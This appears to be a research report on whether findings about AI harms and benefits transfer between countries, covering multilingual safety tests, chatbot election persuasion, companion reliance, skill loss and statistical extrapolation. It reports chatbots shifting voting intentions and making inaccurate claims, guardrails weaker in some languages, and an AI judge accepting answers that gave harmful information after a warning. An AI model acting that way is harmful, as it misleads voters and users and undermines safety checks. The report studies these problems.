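The broadest official test of whether safety in English carries over to other languages is a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere put the same questions to two open models in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human reviewers as well as an AI judge then assessed whether each answer was acceptable.

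On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Rates in other languages were usually slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm.

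English was not always the safest language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, and English trailed the best language by 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. So a buyer can't assume that a model is safer in English without testing it.

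Small tests can make a difference between languages look more certain than it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that one open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, or 9.3 percent. If the true English rate were 4 percent, 75 safe answers in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. The rate in the other languages could therefore be a little over twice the English rate or many times higher. The observed rates can't give a ratio because the English rate is zero. The five languages also shared the same 75 prompts, so the 375 answers contain less information than answers to 375 different prompts would.

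Another AI model marked those answers, which adds further error. Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with their human reviewers and found that they disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Often the answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it. A test with an unchecked AI judge could easily be off by more than the 9.3 percent being measured.

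What counts as harmful also varies by place. The Canadian team translated its questions into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under that standard, some questions about misuse no longer tested for misuse.

The joint exercise used two models that are now old, ran most tests once and had few reviewers per language. It doesn't show how safe the newest commercial chatbots are, which can also have gaps. In 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 800 answers from four major chatbots. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), the chatbots' safeguards were much weaker in Persian than in English.

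Findings about wrong answers to news questions seem to transfer much more evenly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Their journalists checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports in its own account, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, that 45 percent of answers misrepresented the news, regardless of language or region. The journalists checked sourcing and context as well as facts, and a fluent answer can still rely on a bad source. This result probably holds in other countries with similar media, though the assistants have changed since 2025. The harm from a wrong answer may still differ, because not all readers have a reliable newspaper to check it against.

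### Persuasion and false beliefs

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before national elections in three countries. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates, then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

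| Country | Candidate | Increase in share who would vote for that candidate | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

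The effect went in the same direction every time, but its size varied. Someone with only the results on Trump and Harris would have expected about a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found in Canada. The American effect was probably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about the two candidates. The largest shift was also among Americans, about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot question on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American. How settled people's opinions are may therefore predict the effect better than their nationality does, and a country with new parties or unfamiliar candidates could see larger effects than those in the Trump-Harris race.

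Turnout followed a different pattern. In the United States, the chatbot made supporters of its candidate about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. It had no clear effect on turnout in Canada, and in Poland it had a clear effect only among Trzaskowski's supporters. Most participants in all three countries had already said they were certain or almost certain to vote, which left little room for change.

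Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot that hides its purpose might persuade more people, while one that competes with friends, television and rival campaigns might persuade fewer.

All three countries are fairly rich, so the Indian participants in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment are useful for comparison. In 22 of 24 comparisons, they responded differently from participants in Britain or the United States. They were more likely to act on questions of policy and health, for example by giving up part of a bonus, but less likely to strengthen their existing views. These comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who only read the cards, so they show that the Indian participants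 acted more readily overall, but not that AI has a larger effect on them. Because the baseline is higher in India, the same ratio between the chatbot and card groups would mean more extra cases there.

Effects on opinions may not carry over to actions, even among the same people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people did, but the effects on their attitudes did not predict the effects on their actions. A government worried about violence or vote-buying learns little from a study that measured opinions on a 100-point scale.

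Trust in the chatbot is another effect modifier. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. AI persuasion, whether accurate correction or propaganda, may therefore be weaker where people see chatbots as mouthpieces for a foreign company.

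Whether a finding of harm transfers also depends on what the AI was compared with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots moved opinions on American policy issues about 1.5 times as far as short videos of human advocates did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with stronger human persuaders, including elite debaters, and still found the AI more persuasive. Neither study compared a chatbot with neighbours canvassing door to door, which may be the main form of campaigning in a rural district.

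Researchers often choose countries for convenience. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* chose the United States and Britain partly because GPT-4's training data were mostly English and partly because having two main parties made the experiment simpler. Results are hardest to predict for the countries left out for such reasons, with many parties and many languages.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

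No trial seems to have compared emotional reliance on chatbots across countries. The best evidence from a single country is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which participants either talked every day to Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial of this design with 183 people. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

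That is reassuring about the average participant but provides almost no evidence about rare cases. If one user in 500 became severely dependent, a group of 90 would have only about a one-in-six chance of including such a person. People who seek out a companion chatbot may also differ from those whom researchers assign to use one. The same review cites a study in which 90 percent of users were lonely, compared with 53 percent in similar student populations.

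Studies of people who chose to use an AI companion find both benefit and dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users who reported less loneliness but more problematic use, and Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the product. These studies cannot show whether the chatbot caused the dependence or attracted people who were prone to it. The interviewees in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) appear to be American, and many had degrees, so their experiences are a poor guide to those of teenagers in Cairo or widowers in rural Japan.

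Each of the three parts could differ between countries. Exposure depends on price and on how well the chatbot speaks the language. The chance of reliance may depend on the chatbot's manner. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports that Claude is warmer and more polite in Arabic, but nobody seems to have tested whether that makes Arabic speakers rely on it more. The damage depends on whether someone notices that the user is in trouble, so it may be lower for a lonely user who lives with relatives in a country without a crisis line than for one who lives alone in a country with excellent services.

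### Loss of skill and persistence

AI can also harm people by leaving them less able to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question.

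| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the test before anyone had the assistant, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6.

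The ratio of skipping rates with and without AI varied widely between experiments. AI multiplied skipping by about 1.8 in the first experiment, 1.4 in the second and 8 in the third, where hardly anyone in the comparison group skipped. The absolute increases were much closer together, at 9, 3 and 7 percentage points, though the 3-point increase could be due to chance. If the ratio varies this much between experiments by one team on one recruitment platform, there is little reason to expect it to hold in another country.

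All the participants lived in the United States and took part online for pay. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than a pupil facing an exam. They used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that the direction of the effect does transfer. The Turkish trial found the same kind of loss among teenagers in school. In a study of chess learners that Knowledge at Wharton describes, those who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less, and the gap remained weeks after training ended.

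Whether AI harms people's skills probably depends more on how they use it than on where they live. In the second fractions experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents harm, but in the Turkish trial, pupils randomly assigned a chatbot that gave hints showed no loss. Anthropic found that users in low-adoption countries delegate more. If that held for students, it would be a reason to expect greater skill loss there.

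Lost skill does damage only when the AI is unavailable. A nurse whose clinic has a power cut every afternoon has to work without the tool far more often than a nurse in Oslo, so the same loss of skill would hurt more of her patients. But she also gets more practice working without it, which could limit the loss. Which effect matters more depends on her clinic and can't be determined from a laboratory experiment.

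### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

An incident is recorded only if someone notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, and tells an organisation that writes it down. Suppose a country had 50 serious cases last year and each had a 2 percent chance of being recorded. The chance that none were recorded would be about 36 percent, so an empty record would not be surprising. If each case had a 20 percent chance, 50 cases would almost never leave an empty record, so an empty record would be good evidence that there were far fewer than 50.

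Harm is probably least likely to be reported where few people have the means to look for it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and the joint tests by the national institutes. African researchers often supplied data, languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the rules of the evaluation. Kenya, the institutes' only African member, designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. The study covers testing rather than incident reports, but a country that can't run its own tests has to rely on others to investigate its problems.

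A rise in reports does not always mean a rise in harm. If a country opens a hotline for AI complaints and reports go from 5 to 200, the hotline is the most likely explanation. Countries with many journalists and lawyers will also tend to record more incidents, so an adviser who compares countries' lists may wrongly conclude that AI is more dangerous there.

### When poorer users are not more vulnerable

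Users in poorer countries are not always more vulnerable. The Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views on policy and health. More than a third of Koyejo's model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that students with fewer academic resources may be most at risk of losing skills, but their experiments did not test this.

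Vulnerability can also vary more within a country than between countries. Among the Kenyan business owners, the AI adviser lowered earnings only for those who were already struggling. A struggling shopkeeper in Leeds may have more in common with them than successful Kenyan owners do, so Kenyans as a whole would be the wrong group to protect.

The largest mistake is often to leave out what people would do without the tool. Imagine 1,000 parents, each with a sick child, and a chatbot that gives 20 of them dangerous advice. If they would otherwise have called a nurse who gives 5 of them dangerous advice, the chatbot adds 15 cases. If they would otherwise have asked an untrained drug seller who gives 50 of them dangerous advice, the chatbot prevents 30. Local protection is probably weaker in the second place, so each case does more harm there and preventing one does more good. If a regulator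 banned the chatbot there because its users had so little protection, the parents would go back to the drug seller and 30 more of them would get dangerous advice.

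## Calculating the effect to expect in a new place

Once a company or ministry has compared its people, tools, work and local obstacles with those in a study, it can use the differences to estimate the effect to expect, with a range for how wrong the estimate could be. If it has only one study, the main danger is a difference that nobody measured. With several studies, it can also see how much the effect varies from place to place.

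### From one study to one target

The calculation is a weighted average. Researchers sort the people in a study into groups by their effect modifiers, such as experience or schooling, and estimate the effect in each group. Then:

target effect = sum over groups of (group's effect in the study × group's share of the target)

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, prove that this gives the right answer under certain conditions.

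Suppose that in a trial at one company, an AI assistant raises novices' output by 30 percent and doesn't change that of experienced staff, roughly as happened with the customer-support agents in the Philippines. Half of the company's staff are novices, so the average gain is 15 percent. At a second company only 20 percent are novices, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6 percent. If only 60 percent of its staff use the assistant, the expected gain falls to 3.6 percent.

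That last step assumes that 30 percent is the gain for novices who used the assistant. If the trial measured the effect of offering it, and only three-quarters of the novices took up the offer, then those who used it gained 40 percent, and the second company should expect 4.8 percent. The step also assumes that novices and experienced staff are equally likely to use the assistant. The company would gain the full 6 percent if every novice used it, and nothing if all the novices were among the 40 percent of staff who ignore it.

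Percentage gains can also mislead because novices usually produce less than experienced workers. If a novice handles two cases an hour and an experienced colleague three, a 30 percent gain for the novice is only 0.6 cases an hour. Total output then rises by 12 percent instead of 15 at the first company, and by about 4 percent instead of 6 at the second. A firm that cares about total output should weight each group's gain by its share of output instead of its share of staff.

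The formula works under four conditions:

1. The researchers measured every important effect modifier, and the target knows how common each group is among its own people.
2. Every group in the target also appeared in the study.
3. The tool, the comparator and the outcome are the same in both places.
4. One person's gain does not depend on how many other people use the tool.

Suppose a tenth of the second company's staff have never used a computer, and the trial included nobody like them. If the assistant could plausibly lower their output by 20 percent or raise it by 30, this group could subtract 2 percentage points from the company's average effect or add 3.

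The fourth condition often fails when a small programme becomes a national one. *Interpolating and Extrapolating Impact Estimates* (Labarta, Lybbert and colleagues, 2025), a review for the agricultural research network CGIAR, describes a project that told disadvantaged pupils how well they were doing before they applied to secondary schools. Those who got this feedback were 13 percent more likely to finish school on time. When researchers simulated giving it to everyone, the gain fell to between 2 and 9 percent, probably because the pupils were now competing for the same places. The benefit of an AI tool that writes better job applications or shop advertisements could easily shrink in the same way as more people use it.

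### An effect modifier that nobody measured

Suppose half of the novices and half of the experienced staff in the trial had a supervisor who checked their AI-assisted work, and the researchers did not record this.

| | Supervisor checks | Nobody checks | Average in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | +50% | +10% | +30% |
| Experienced staff | +10% | −10% | 0% |

The researchers see only the last column, so the second company still expects a gain of 6 percent. The true gain is 18 percent if supervisors there check everyone's work, but output falls by 6 percent if nobody checks. A larger trial would not help, because it would only estimate the last column more precisely.

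If every employee in the trial had such a supervisor, the researchers would report gains of 50 and 10 percent and could not detect the problem from their data.

The second company can still work out how common an unmeasured feature must be for the assistant to be worth buying. If the assistant pays for itself at a gain of 2 percent, on these figures at least a third of the staff must have a supervisor who checks their work. A manager who knows that half of them do can buy the assistant without knowing the exact gain. In practice the company would have to guess the effects in the table, but a guess that it can debate is better than using 6 percent without considering supervision.

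In an example cited by Labarta and colleagues, Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer tried to predict the effects of job training in one place from results in another. They succeeded only when they had detailed information on the trainees, especially their earnings before the training.

### Three ways to do the calculation

Sorting people into groups is easy with two levels of experience, but adding age, schooling, language and typing speed would leave many groups with one person or nobody. Statisticians therefore use one of three kinds of estimator, and Egami and Hartman give formulas for each.

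A weighting estimator counts some participants more heavily than others so that the study resembles the target. Novices make up 50 percent of the trial but 20 percent of the second company, so each novice counts as 0.4 of a person and each experienced colleague as 1.6.

An outcome-model estimator uses the participants' results to build two models, one that predicts a person's output with the assistant and one that predicts it without. The analyst applies both models to everyone on the second company's staff list and averages the difference between the two predictions.

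A combined estimator, called doubly robust, starts with the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts gains of 25 percent for novices and 5 percent for experienced staff, which gives 9 percent for the second company. In the trial, these predictions were 5 points too low for novices and 5 points too high for experienced staff. Weighted to match the second company, the errors average −3 points, and 9 − 3 gives the correct 6 percent. If the model had been right, its errors would have averaged zero, and poor weights would not have changed the result. The combined estimator therefore needs only the model or the weights to be right, and it is usually the safest choice.

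None of the three methods can adjust for a modifier that nobody measured, and weighting also makes the estimate less precise. By a common rule of thumb, a trial of 1,000 people, half weighted 0.4 and half 1.6, is about as informative as an unweighted trial of 735. If novices were 5 percent of the trial and 80 percent of the target population, the trial would be only about as informative as an unweighted trial of 78, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on 50 novices.

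Egami and Hartman applied all three to an experiment in Miami in which canvassers talked to voters at their doors to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Their estimates of the effect among all adults in Florida were close to the original ones but more uncertain. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ideology, religion and party, the only features that both the experiment and a survey of Florida had recorded. Such work is typically limited in this way, because the adjustment can't use a feature recorded in only one of the two places.

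### Several studies and the prediction interval

Researchers who have several studies usually combine them in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of their results. The simplest kind treats the true effect as the same everywhere, so that studies differ only by chance. A more realistic kind uses this model:

study's result = average effect + this site's difference from the average + chance error

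Between-site variation is the spread of the middle term. Larger studies reduce the chance error but not the between-site variation. The two are hard to tell apart in small studies. In the Penda trial, for example, chance could explain why two of the 16 clinics did not fit the pattern of the rest.

Someone who wants to know what will happen at a new site needs a prediction interval, the range in which the effect there is likely to fall:

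average effect ± t × √(between-site variance + squared standard error of the average)

The between-site variance is the square of the between-site standard deviation. The multiplier t is about 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few, because a few studies give only a rough estimate of how much sites differ.

Suppose five large studies find that an AI tool raises output by 3, 3, 15, 27 and 27 percent, with negligible chance error within each study. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 12, so the standard error of the mean is 12 ÷ √5, or about 5.4. The usual convention is to set the degrees of freedom to the number of studies minus two, which is three here and gives a t value of about 3.18. The 95 percent interval for the effect at a new site is therefore 15 ± 3.18 × √(12² + 5.4²), or roughly −27 to 57 percent.

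All five studies found a gain, but the chance of a loss at the next site is about one in six. Readers would miss this risk if a report gave only the range for the average, 0 to 30 percent.

| Studies | Between-site standard deviation | Range for the average | Range for a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0 to 30 | −27 to 57 |
| 50 | 12 | 12 to 18 | −9 to 39 |
| 50 | 6 | 13 to 17 | 3 to 27 |

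Forty-five more studies make the estimate of the average effect very precise but still leave a wide range for the effect at the next site. In the last row, researchers have also found an effect modifier that explains three-quarters of the between-site variance, and the range is for a site where that modifier has its average value. Once the average is known this precisely, learning why sites differ narrows the range more than studying another fifty sites would.

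In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) use the interval to decide whether to run a new experiment. A policymaker picks the smallest effect that would make the programme worthwhile. The existing evidence is enough if the whole interval lies above or below that figure; otherwise, a new experiment is justified. For a tool that pays for itself at an effect of 2 percent, only the last row of the table has an interval that excludes 2 percent.

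### The average gain from generative AI

In an early meta-analysis, *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) collected 45 studies, mostly randomized, of generative AI in work tasks such as coding, customer support and advertising. They could express the results of 41 of these as percentage changes, which gave 1,161 estimates. Their preferred average is a productivity gain of 17 percent for a task done with AI.

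The average depends a great deal on how Coupé and Wu calculated it. The plain mean of all the estimates was 26 percent. When they treated the true effect as the same everywhere, which gives the most precise estimates nearly all the weight, the average was 1.5 percent. That method fits poorly here, because they attribute 99.9 percent of the variation between estimates to real differences rather than chance.

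Coupé and Wu also checked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results over dull ones. This bias makes small, imprecise studies show larger effects than big ones. A correction that estimates what a perfectly precise study would find lowered the average to 7.4 percent. Another standard correction, which assumes that the bias matters mainly for the least precise studies, left it at 17 percent. Coupé and Wu prefer the second, but a cautious planner would consider both figures.

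Even 17 percent is a poor forecast for any one workplace. The standard error of the average is 2.9 points. If the 41 studies counted about equally, the standard deviation between studies is roughly 19 points (2.9 × √41), and the prediction interval runs from about a 20 percent loss to a 55 percent gain. This calculation is rough, and the spread includes differences in tasks, tools and ways of measuring output as well as differences between places. On these figures, about four in five new results would be positive, close to the 83 percent of estimates that were.

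Coupé and Wu found little that explained the spread. Gains averaged about 22 percent in the quantity of work and about 8 percent in its quality, but that difference could be due to chance. The differences between software and other work, and between ChatGPT and other tools, could also be due to chance.

The review covers only papers in English and does not break down its results by country. It includes the Taobao experiment, the Kenyan trial of a business adviser, research on the British labour market and a study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The 17 percent figure is not a world average, and it does not show whether gains are larger or smaller in poorer countries.

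### How such predictions have performed outside AI

AI tools are too new for anyone to have checked many predictions of this kind, but researchers have done so in other fields. The largest test used a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher creates comparable groups. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. Dehejia and colleagues measured this effect in 142 census samples from 61 countries, then predicted it in each sample from the others.

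The average effect was about 4 percentage points. When the source and target were similar, the predictions were right on average. When they differed by about $9,500 in GDP per capita, the error was typically about 8 points, twice the average effect. Geographic distance hardly mattered up to about 10,000 kilometres.

Adjusting for features of the country, such as its income and the share of women who work, improved the predictions far more than adjusting for the mothers' age and schooling. For a second outcome, whether the mother had a job, adjusting for the mothers' features did not help. This is discouraging for the formula based on novices and experienced staff, because a trial in one country cannot show how national features change the effect. An employer in Lilongwe can adjust an American result for its mix of staff and still miss most of the difference.

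Dehejia and colleagues' predictions became fairly reliable only once they had about 50 samples. From then on, when they predicted from the most similar earlier sample, the errors ranged from −3 to 2 points. Their prediction intervals almost always contained the true effect, but even with more than 100 samples and about 10 million women, the intervals were too wide to rule out an effect of zero. By then there was little uncertainty left about the average effect. The intervals were wide because the effect varied between places in ways that the available data could not explain.

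This case was easy in one respect, because the "treatment" and the outcome were identical everywhere. No AI tool has been tested in 50 trials that all used the same comparator and outcome.

Development programmes are closer to AI trials in how much they vary. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) used 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, from bed nets to microfinance. She calculated that someone relying on the existing evidence would typically be right 67 percent of the time about whether a similar programme's effect was positive or negative, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was 2.15 times the average effect.

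The chance of correctly predicting whether a programme's effect would be positive or negative was at least 90 percent for the effects of bed nets on malaria, text-message reminders on attendance, and conditional cash payments on school enrolment. It was barely above 50 percent for most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy lessons. Bed nets work in much the same way wherever there are mosquitoes, but the benefit of a loan depends on the business it pays for. By analogy, the effects of an AI tool that reads scans should be easier to predict than those of one that advises shopkeepers.

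Vivalt also found that region explained little of the variation, apart from larger effects in the Middle East and North Africa. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, and she reports in the version published in 2020 that this holds even after allowing for study size.

Labarta and colleagues describe a case in Kenya where teachers on fixed-term contracts raised pupils' results when an international charity hired them. Teachers hired by the government on identical contracts had no effect, partly because of political opposition. Labarta and colleagues also cite a comparison of "nudges", small changes in how organisations present choices to people. Nudges improved the outcome by 33.5 percent on average in trials published in academic journals, compared with 8.1 percent in trials by the units that governments and other organisations set up to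 use them at scale. A ministry that takes over an AI tutor from the start-up that built it should expect some loss of this kind, though these figures don't show how large it will be.

### When the first sites are unusually favourable

A prediction interval treats the new site as a random draw from the same population as the sites already studied, but early sites are seldom a random sample. The best evidence comes from Opower, a programme that sent American households information to encourage them to save energy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. He used the first ten sites to predict the effect at the other 101, and the predictions were much too high.

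This happened even though the first ten sites alone had detailed records on 512,000 households, according to a World Bank blog post. Energy companies in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more to it. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to others.

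An invented example shows why more trials may not reveal the problem. Out of 100 firms, 20 have keen managers and tidy records and would gain 15 percent from an AI tool, while the other 80 would gain 5 percent. The first ten trials all take place among those 20 firms, and each finds a gain of 15 percent. The between-site variation looks like zero, and the prediction interval narrows around 15 percent. The average gain over all 100 firms would be 7 percent, and four out of five firms would gain a third of the trial estimate.

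Many early AI trials took place at favourable sites, such as Penda's well-run clinics and the Ghanaian schools whose own network built the maths tutor. Someone applying those results elsewhere should ask how the sites came to take part, and treat the results as closer to the top of the likely range of effects than to the middle.

Early results can also be unrepresentative because conditions change over time. Labarta and colleagues cite work by Rosenzweig and Udry showing that effects measured in poorer countries vary with economic conditions and the weather. A trial of AI advice for farmers in a good year may therefore be a poor guide to the advice's effect in a drought, even in the same village.

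### Testing whether the sign carries over

Even when the size of an effect is too uncertain to be useful, it may be possible to say whether the tool helps or harms. Egami and Hartman propose a test for this that uses several results from different places, groups, treatment versions or outcomes. For each result, the analyst calculates a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing a gain at least as large as the one observed if the tool did not help. The analyst then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest to assess how many places have a gain.

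With many places, a few p-values will be small by chance, so the test includes a correction. For five countries, the analyst multiplies the smallest p-value by 5, the next smallest by 4, and so on, then counts the results that stay below 0.05.

| Country | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 |
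| E | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |

These invented figures support the claim that the tool helps in at least four of the five countries. If country D's p-value had been 0.03, its corrected value would have been 0.06, and the figures would support only the claim that the tool helps in at least three.

To extend the conclusion to a sixth country, the analyst has to assume that its effect lies between the smallest and largest of the five. If all five are positive, the sixth must be too, but if only four are, the sixth country might resemble country E. This assumption is much weaker than those behind the formula for size, but it still rules out some targets. Egami and Hartman reanalysed an experiment in Zimbabwe in which making opposition supporters feel afraid reduced their willingness to dissent. The result held in all 26 comparisons, but most of the measures were hypothetical questions, and the only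 real act measured was choosing a wristband with a political slogan, so Egami and Hartman apply the conclusion only to low-risk forms of dissent.

On the fertility data, the test supported a positive effect on family size in at least 104 of 134 results, or 78 percent, and the evidence was strongest in richer countries. It found very little evidence of an effect on mothers' employment. Egami and Hartman also tested six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda that gave voters information about politicians. The evidence did not show an effect in the expected direction on voting or turnout in any of the groups studied. Proving that the information had no effect would need a different test.

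In the election experiments with chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland, all six uncertainty ranges for the effect on voting intentions lay above zero. The effect should therefore have the same sign in any country where the true effect is at least as large as the smallest of the six. It could reverse where people strongly distrust the chatbot.

The Kenyan trial of a business adviser is a much weaker guide. It found both positive and negative effects, so a lender in Peru that wants to offer a similar adviser cannot use the trial to predict even the sign of the average effect.

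## Collecting evidence that would settle the question

The lender in Peru cannot predict even the sign of the adviser's effect from the Kenyan trial, but it can collect its own evidence. Some of that evidence takes days to collect and some takes more than a year, so it makes sense to start with the quickest. The adviser raises profits only if every link in the causal chain holds, so a test that finds one broken link can make a trial unnecessary. Passing one test is weaker evidence, because another link may still fail.

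### Five kinds of evidence, from cheap to expensive

Suppose the adviser covers its cost if it raises shopkeepers' profits by 3 percent on average.

The quickest test is a set of real questions. The Center for Global Development recommends at least 30 to 50 examples covering the main kinds of user, scored on two or three qualities, including safety. Fifty questions from shopkeepers, in their own Spanish or Quechua, would expose a bad tool but could miss rare but dangerous errors. A tool that gives ruinous advice one time in twenty has about an 8 percent chance of answering all 50 without doing so.

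Next, the lender could offer the adviser to 100 shopkeepers for two weeks and record who uses it once and who comes back. The high performers in Kenya gained about 15 percent. If Peruvian users gained as much, about a fifth of the shopkeepers would have to use the adviser for the average gain to reach 3 percent. If only ten are still asking questions in the second week, the lender can probably stop there. Heavy use would be weaker evidence, since two weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off.

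Someone should then visit the users and ask what they did with the last suggestion they received. In Kenya the low performers acted on the advice, but often on the wrong parts of it, so the visitor needs to judge whether each change was sound. In a clinic, the same check would mean counting how often the recommended drug is in stock.

A small randomized trial covers the whole chain, but it may not settle much because profits vary so widely. The Kenyan trial had 640 owners, and its estimate of the average gain was uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. With 400 shopkeepers, the uncertainty would be about 11 points. The lender could detect a very large loss or gain, but it would need roughly 13,000 shopkeepers to estimate the average gain to within 2 points. A trial of how fast call-centre agents work would need far fewer people, because their speed varies much less than shop profits.

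Only a trial across several sites shows how much the effect varies between places, which determines the prediction interval for the next one.

| Evidence | Time | Result against transfer | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 local questions, marked by an expert | Days | Fewer than 35 good answers, or any dangerous one | At least 45 good answers and none dangerous |
| Offer to 100 shopkeepers | Two weeks | Fewer than 20 still use it in week two | At least 50 still use it without reminders |
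| Visits to 50 users | One or two weeks | Most can't carry out the advice, or choose the bad parts | Most have made a change that the expert thinks sound |
| Randomized trial with 400 shopkeepers | About six months | Whole uncertainty range below 3 percent | Whole range above 3 percent |
| Randomized trial in ten towns | A year or more | Whole prediction interval for a new town below 3 percent | Whole interval above 3 percent |

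These thresholds are only examples, but the lender should write down its own before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who hoped for 50 regular users and got 18 could easily argue that 18 is enough. Many results will fall between the two columns, and the lender will then have to decide whether the next row is worth paying for.

Funders sometimes ask first for the evidence in the last two rows of the table. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises them to match the evaluation to the product's stage of development and not to demand impact evaluations too early.

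### Choosing where to run a trial

The most detailed work on where to run a trial concerns mobile money, a way of sending cash by phone. From 2014 to 2016, researchers ran an experiment with 813 pairs of migrants in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and their families in Gaibandha, a poor, distant district. They trained a random half to use a mobile money service. The migrants sent more money home, and rural poverty fell. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) asked where to run the next trials to decide, for each migration route in South Asia, whether the training was worth its cost. They had 41 candidate routes in Bangladesh, 60 in Pakistan and 740 in India.

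Their method has four steps:

1. Predict the effect on every route, with a range of uncertainty. Half the weight goes to an economic model of how migrants decide what to send, which the researchers fitted to the original trial. The other half goes to the assumption that routes with similar distances and family incomes have similar effects.
2. Pick a candidate site and simulate the result that a trial there might produce.
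3. Use that result to update the predictions for all routes, and offer the training wherever the predicted benefit exceeds the cost.
4. Average the total benefit over many simulations, then repeat for the other candidates and choose the best.

A good study site is one whose result would change decisions elsewhere, so it has to resemble many other places, including some where the decision is in doubt. Gechter and colleagues call a route marginal if, for example, there is at least a 25 percent chance that the training is worth its cost there and at least a 25 percent chance that it isn't. More evidence is useless for a route where the training is almost certainly worth its cost.

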